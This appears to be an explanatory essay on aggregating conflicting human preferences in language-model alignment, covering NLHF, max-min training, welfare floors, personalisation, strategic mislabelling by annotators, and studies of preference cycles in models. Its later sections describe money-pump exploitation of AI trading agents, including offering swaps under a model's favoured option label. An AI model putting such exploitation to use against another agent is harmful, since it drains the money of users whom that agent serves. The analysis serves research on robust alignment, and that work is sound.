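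The upper limits aren't always so accurate. If every pair splits evenly, each of three answers gets a third, even one that nobody ranks first. Duplicates are a bigger problem. If the developer adds a copy of the minority's answer to the 60–40 case, the lowest win rates are 60%, 40% and 40%, and the minority's position rises from 40% of the total to 57%. The copy would not change a maximal lottery. The method can use anonymous comparisons, but a developer should first group answers by the position they take. Finding an answer's lowest win rate is also much harder among all possible texts than in a short list.

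### Max-min training and welfare floors

Max-min training protects whichever group is worst off. In 2024, Chakraborty and co-authors introduced MaxMin-RLHF, which sorts annotators into groups, fits a reward model to each, and trains one policy to raise the lowest average reward of any group. They reported that it raised win rates for minority groups by over 33% without making the majority worse off.

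Suppose two groups want opposite answers, and each scores its favourite 1 and the other 0. Max-min training gives each answer half the time. Group size doesn't matter, so a minority gets its answer half the time whether it makes up 40% of people or 1%. If Ana, Bob and Carla are three separate groups whose scores are evenly spaced, max-min training gives each colour a third of the time, so it can respond to a cycle between groups.

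The hard part of max-min training is comparing scores across groups, because preference comparisons alone don't provide a common scale and the developer has to choose one. Adding ten to all of one group's scores leaves the Bradley–Terry fit equally good, but that group then looks well off and the policy stops protecting it. The robust lotteries described earlier avoid this problem by protecting each group's win rate instead. Max-min training also needs labels that identify groups, or enough data per annotator to infer them, and it can sacrifice a lot of average utility for a small group.

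A welfare floor is a more moderate form of protection. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat alignment as a choice among a model's possible effects on people. They describe each choice between two answers by the difference α in the answers' features. For a model with parameters θ, the impact is

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\,\big(\sigma(\alpha^\top\theta) - \tfrac12\big)\big]$$

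which measures how much more of each feature users get than if the model chose by coin toss. If person n's utility is a weighted sum of features with weights θₙ, that person's gain over a coin toss is θₙᵀψ. All gains are linear in ψ, and the possible impacts form a convex set, so the developer can maximise the average gain subject to a minimum for each person. A floor of zero means that nobody is worse off than with coin tosses. The highest floor that everyone can reach at once is the max-min solution.

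Because the floors apply across all prompts, a group can lose on one question and gain on another. Unlike NLHF, this addresses the problem of the same people being in the minority every time. The target is still a single weighted score for each answer, so it can't represent a majority cycle.

Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed data on 2,387 annotators' preferences between chatbot answers. Ordinary RLHF left some annotators worse off than choosing answers by coin toss would have, and so did maximising average utility. Setting floors on individual utility prevented this but lowered the average, with most of the loss coming from protecting a few people. The researchers had to estimate each annotator's preferences separately from 15 features of the text, so the protection depends on how accurate those estimates are.

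### Personalisation

A personalised model can give different answers to people who disagree. Training a separate model for each user would take far too much data, so most methods adapt a shared model to each user. Halpern and colleagues explain that these methods describe the user by a few numbers, estimated from a handful of comparisons. With a 60–40 split, the minority can get its preferred answer every time. Ana, Bob and Carla each get their favourite colour, so the cycle in their combined preferences does no harm. However, one reward function per user still can't express a single person's cyclic judgments.

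Personalisation needs data that identifies users, and it can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. It also doesn't help when one output affects everyone, such as the text of a public notice.

Grouping users is a middle course that works with NLHF. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) keep one mixture of answers for each named group. Each user gets a weighted average of the mixtures for their groups, and each comparison they make updates all of those mixtures. The groups can overlap, and one comparison per person is enough. With enough people, the distortion in every group is at most D(κ), measured against the best single mixture for that group. A group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite answer that the KL constraint allows.

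They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person and six overlapping groups. The worst-off group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary NLHF. That group did worse under NLHF than it would have if the model had ignored the votes and given every coffee equally often, which had a distortion of 1.12. The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. For a group with a tenth of the population, it would take about a million comparisons to guarantee that no rival wins by more than 0.14. The tests also used short, fixed lists of answers, so they don't show how well the method would work for open-ended text.

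### Incentives to misreport

Annotators who know how a developer will use their labels may label strategically. When there is a Condorcet winner, the earlier guarantee means that if a single annotator lies, their chance of getting an answer they prefer to the winner can't exceed their chance of getting one they like less. They can still gain in average utility, though. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers b, a, c from best to worst, another ranks them a, b, c, and a third ranks them c, a, b, so a is the Condorcet winner. If the first claims to rank a last, the votes form a cycle and the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. The first annotator gains if their utility for a is below the average of their utilities for b and c.

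False labels can also end a cycle. In the 40–35–25 population, the equilibrium gives answer a 50% of the time, which is bad for the 35% who rank b over c over a. If they claim to prefer c to b, c beats both other answers and the equilibrium always gives c. They gain from this if the value they place on c is more than 29% of the way from their value for a to their value for b.

Random dictatorship removes the incentive, because a person's report counts only when the draw picks that person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce its average effect, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. But the loss of average utility has no upper limit. In the worst case, a majority with weak preferences overrides a few people with very strong ones.

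They also prove that RLHF with one anonymous reward model has the same average effect as following a randomly drawn labeller. If labellers choose reliably, they have no reason to lie. Their model gives answers at the rates its scores predict, as RLHF does at β = 1. In the earlier Borda count example, voters gained by misreporting because the policy always gave the top-scoring answer. Strong optimisation against the scores therefore gives labellers a reason to misreport that the scores alone do not.

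Reward ensembles that pick a policy at random share some of random dictatorship's protection against lying. Under max-min training, however, a group gains by seeming worse off than it is. With full personalisation, lying mostly hurts the liar. Kleine Buening and co-authors propose taking a median of estimates instead of pooling all the labels, so that no single labeller can move the result far.

### Matching the method to the task

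NLHF is a good choice when labels are anonymous, everyone must get the same policy, and the developer accepts that a majority decides every prompt without a cycle. The case for choosing it over RLHF is strongest when cycles are likely or when the compared answers differ from those the model will give. If minority views should appear in proportion to their support, a reward ensemble or population-proportional learning is more suitable. If the developer can link labels to people, group mixtures or welfare floors are worth considering first, because NLHF discards that information.

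In the table, RLHF and NLHF have a small KL penalty.

| Method | Can it represent a majority cycle? | Minority's answer in a 60–40 split | Data needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | almost never | anonymous comparisons | ignores intensity; depends on sampled answers |
| NLHF | yes | almost never | anonymous comparisons | ignores intensity; many preference-model calls |
| Reward ensemble | yes, if a mix of rankings can produce it | 40% of the time | reliable vote shares | several policies |
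| Population-proportional | yes | 40% of the time | reliable vote shares | sensitive to duplicates |
| Max-min | yes, between groups | 50% of the time | labels linked to groups | lower average utility; needs a common scale |
| Welfare floors | no | depends on the floor and other prompts | many comparisons per person | relies on chosen features |
| Personalisation | not needed between users | always, for those who prefer it | comparisons linked to users | privacy; narrower range of views |

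## Whether a model trained on cyclic judgments can be exploited

An equilibrium policy wins, on average, at least half its comparisons against any rival, but that guarantee doesn't cover a series of choices. Someone with cyclic preferences may pay for several trades, each of which looks like an improvement, and end up with the item they started with and less money. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many take it as evidence that cyclic preferences are irrational. If they are right, training on cyclic judgments might produce an AI agent that anyone can exploit in this way.

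The guarantee for a single comparison also assumes that the opponent can't see the policy's answer before replying. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c, and 55% prefer c to a. The maximal lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. An opponent who sees the answer first can reply to a with c, to b with a, and to c with b, and wins 60% of comparisons on average. A money pump uses this advantage repeatedly and charges money each time.

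### Three trades and three fees

Suppose an AI agent holds b and follows the majority whenever a trader offers it a swap for a fee. The fees are too small to change any majority.

| Agent holds | Offer | Share who prefer the offered item | Total paid after the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | a for $1 | 60% | $1 |
| a | c for $1 | 55% | $2 |
| c | b for $1 | 70% | $3 |

The agent now holds b again, and the trader can start over. An agent can also go in circles without anyone trying to exploit it. For example, a writing tool that replaces its draft whenever a preference model favours a new one could keep cycling through the same three drafts, adding to the computing bill each time.

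Recomputing the maximal lottery for each offer doesn't protect the agent. With only two items, the lottery always picks the majority's choice, so the agent makes the same three trades. A KL penalty only slows the losses. At τ = 0.25, with a reference policy that picks each item half the time, the agent accepts the three offers 60%, 55% and 69% of the time. If the trader repeats every refused offer, they need about five offers instead of three to collect three fees.

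An agent that draws once from the three-way lottery pays nothing as long as it keeps the result. The lottery alone does not protect it, because if the draw gives b, 60% of people still prefer a, and an agent that reconsiders will pay to switch to a.

### Seeing the whole menu

Brandl and Brandt reply that the money pump works because the trader offers one pair at a time and never all the mixtures of a, b and c together. An agent that could choose from all the mixtures would pick the maximal lottery. This lottery ties with each of the three items, so the agent would then have no reason to pay for a swap.

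Even when preferences cycle, a menu has a best mixture if it is closed and bounded and contains every mixture of its members. Brandl and Brandt take this result from Hugo Sonnenschein, who proved it in 1971 for continuous and convex preferences. They also show that a mixture chosen from one menu is still chosen from any smaller menu that contains it, and that a mixture chosen from each of two menus is also chosen when the menus are combined. Neither of these consistency properties requires transitive preferences.

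But these properties don't rule out the money pump. The mixtures of a and b alone don't include the three-way lottery, so an agent can have both properties and still choose a over b, b over c, and c over a.

The reply works best when people can carry out the mixture itself. In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates have cyclic preferences over budget proposals, and the best mixture gives education 25% of the money, transport 26.7%, health 30% and the military 18.3%. The delegates can adopt that split as the budget instead of drawing one proposal at random. A language model has to draw a single answer, and a majority may then prefer a different one.

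Brandl and Brandt also cite Peter Fishburn's objection that using a money pump to judge cyclic preferences already assumes transitivity, because preferences over amounts of money are transitive. This objection seems weak for an agent that spends a user's money, because the user presumably prefers having more of it.

### What foresight can prevent

An agent that knows the three offers in advance can escape the simple pump. It can predict that if it held c, it would pay to get b back. Buying c would therefore leave it with b and less money, which is worse than keeping a. So it buys a and stops, having paid one fee for an item most people prefer to b.

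*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) describes a pump that defeats this kind of planning because the trader keeps making offers after the agent refuses. The argument assumes that the agent still expects to choose rationally in the future, even after it has made an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removes this assumption by using problems in which every recommended choice ends the trading.

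Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a pump of this kind. Suppose the agent holds b and knows that the trader will make these offers in order, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay a fee and keep b.
2. Swap b for c, free of charge.
3. Swap b for a, free of charge.

If the agent reached the last offer, it would take a, because most people prefer a to b. At the second offer, refusing c would therefore lead to a, so the agent would take c, because most people prefer c to a. At the first offer, refusing to pay the fee would therefore lead to c. Most people prefer b to c even after a small fee, so the agent pays, though it could have kept b for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a longer version can cost the agent more than $1,000,000 if the preferences still hold after each small payment.

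An agent that can hold mixtures can be exploited in another way. Suppose it holds a coin toss between b and c, and the trader will offer to swap b for a if the coin gives b. The agent knows it would accept, so it effectively holds a coin toss between a and c. If we draw once from each toss, the result of the b-or-c toss wins 54% of comparisons with the result of the a-or-c toss. The agent will therefore pay to rule out the later swap, although it could have refused the swap instead. Gustafsson uses a pump of this form to defend the independence principle, which says that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options should not reverse a preference between them. Comparing mixtures by their average margin violates that principle.

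### Committing to a plan

The remaining defence is to adopt a plan and stick to it. Edward McClennen developed this idea, called resolute choice, in a 1990 book. In the three-offer problem above, a resolute agent could draw from the three-way lottery before trading starts and then get the result without paying a fee. If it draws a, it has to refuse c. If it draws b, it has to refuse a. If it draws c, it has to refuse the offer to keep b for a fee. In each case it turns down exactly one offer that a majority prefers to its plan.

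Gustafsson examines six versions of resolute choice and rejects all of them as replies to the money-pump argument. If the agent follows its plan while preferring to break it, it chooses against its overall preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it escapes only by giving up the cyclic preferences, so they still look irrational. If it makes itself unable to break the plan, it uses an option the original problem didn't include, and a trader could make that option too expensive to use.

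These objections concern what a rational person could do. A developer has an easier problem, because software can store the drawn answer and block any replacement with almost no effort. Gustafsson is right that this changes the decision problem, but developers are free to change it. The drawback is that the agent will also refuse improvements, such as a new answer d that beats a, b and c.

A looser rule would let the agent trade but never take back an item it has given up. With three items, it would then pay at most two fees. But an agent that starts with b would buy a, then c, and then refuse to buy b back. It would end up with c, although 70% of people prefer b to c.

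### Where the cycle is after training

In NLHF, the cycle is in the training payoff, and the trained policy need not have cyclic preferences. For a given prompt, the policy gives each answer one probability, and ranking answers by probability can't produce a cycle. In the worked example, the ranking is a, then c, then b. Halpern and colleagues warn that a policy need not inherit the desirable properties of the reward model used to train it, and likewise it need not inherit undesirable properties of a payoff, such as cycles.

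Cyclic choices can still appear across prompts. If a developer trained a model on Ana, Bob and Carla's votes for the prompts "Red or blue?", "Blue or green?" and "Green or red?", the model would learn to answer red, blue and green. An agent that used those answers to decide on trades would be open to a money pump.

Ordinary RLHF would train a model to give the same three answers. A reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, so red can score above blue on one prompt while green scores above red on another. The Bradley–Terry model rules out cycles only among answers to the same prompt. Choosing RLHF over NLHF therefore doesn't protect an agent that makes a series of two-way choices.

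### Cycles in models' own choices

In the best-known test, large models' stated preferences contained few cycles. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then sampled groups of three outcomes and estimated how often the choices formed a cycle. The rate was much lower for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It was below 1% for the largest models, whereas coin flips would give 25%.

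A cycle rate below 1% doesn't make a model safe from money pumps. The 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million groups of three, so even a rate of 0.1% would mean some 20,000 cycles, and a trader needs only one stable cycle. The test also averaged over both orders of each pair. On close pairs, GPT-4o tended to choose the option labelled "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the one labelled "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. But a trader who controls the labels could give each new offer the favoured label, and might get such a model to swap back and forth between two items without any cycle in its preferences.

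In a follow-up, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found similar results in newer models. They fitted a separate ranking for each of seven models in each of four subject areas. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and the choices passed checks for transitivity.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found much less coherence when they varied how good an outcome was. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote three better and three worse versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives. Against the same alternative, a coherent model should always choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. This table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 met that standard.

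| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one. The standard is strict, since a fall from 50% to 48% at one step counts as a failure even though it reverses no majority. But when a majority does reverse, the failure is easy to exploit. Suppose a model prefers A to B, but prefers B to A+, an improved version of A. A trader can give the model B in exchange for A+, then A in exchange for B. After these two trades, the model has a worse version of what it started with.

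Differences in the tests may explain much of the disagreement. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher fitted utility. Ajayi and colleagues deliberately excluded outcomes that could be improved only in quantity, and numbers are probably easier to compare consistently than qualities. Fitting a single scale also hides small reversals that are visible in the raw choices.

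Smaller open-weight models show clearer cycles. In one of Chawla and colleagues' moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models and found intransitive choices only in the chat and instruct versions, not in the base models. There were only a few such cases, so this is weak evidence that fine-tuning creates cycles. Meta's published methods for fine-tuning Llama are based on Bradley–Terry scores, so if fine-tuning did create the cycles, it did so without NLHF.

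An agent that trades for a user can lose money even without a cyclic ranking. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single utility function could reproduce models' numerical estimates of what a person wants. Suppose an agent estimates that its user values x at $50 and y at $30, but would pay $30 to exchange y for x. If the user starts with y, a trader can charge $30 to exchange it for x, buy x back for $50, and sell y back for $30, which leaves the user with y and $10 less.

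It isn't clear that stated preferences predict how an agent would trade. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other work won a competition. AI judges, who didn't know which outcome was at stake, preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to try hard improved their work, with a win rate of 76.8%. A model might therefore refuse to pay for trades that follow a cycle in its questionnaire answers, or trade badly even though its answers are consistent.

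Nobody seems to have published a test of whether NLHF-trained models have cyclic preferences or can be exploited by money pumps. Researchers usually judge equilibrium training by win rates. For example, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), a study of direct Nash optimization, reports that its tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored above Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on four win rates. A direct test could train copies of one model with NLHF and RLHF on the same cyclic votes, then offer each copy a series of swaps for a fee. Including pairs absent from training would show whether any cyclic preferences extend to new choices.

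### Whether training must produce one ranking

A model that answers separate questions doesn't need one consistent ranking to avoid a money pump, because it holds nothing that a trader can swap. An agent that buys, sells or revises things does need protection, but it can get this by following one consistent ranking throughout each task. With the reward ensembles described earlier, the system could draw Ana's, Bob's or Carla's ranking at the start of each task. No trader could then lead the agent in a circle during the task, and over many tasks the choices would still reproduce the 2-to-1 votes.

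To avoid exploitation, the agent must keep the same ranking for as long as it holds the items. If it keeps its purchases but draws a new ranking every day, a trader can offer it green when it holds red, blue when it holds green, and red when it holds blue. Two of the three rankings favour each swap, so the trader collects a fee about two days in three.
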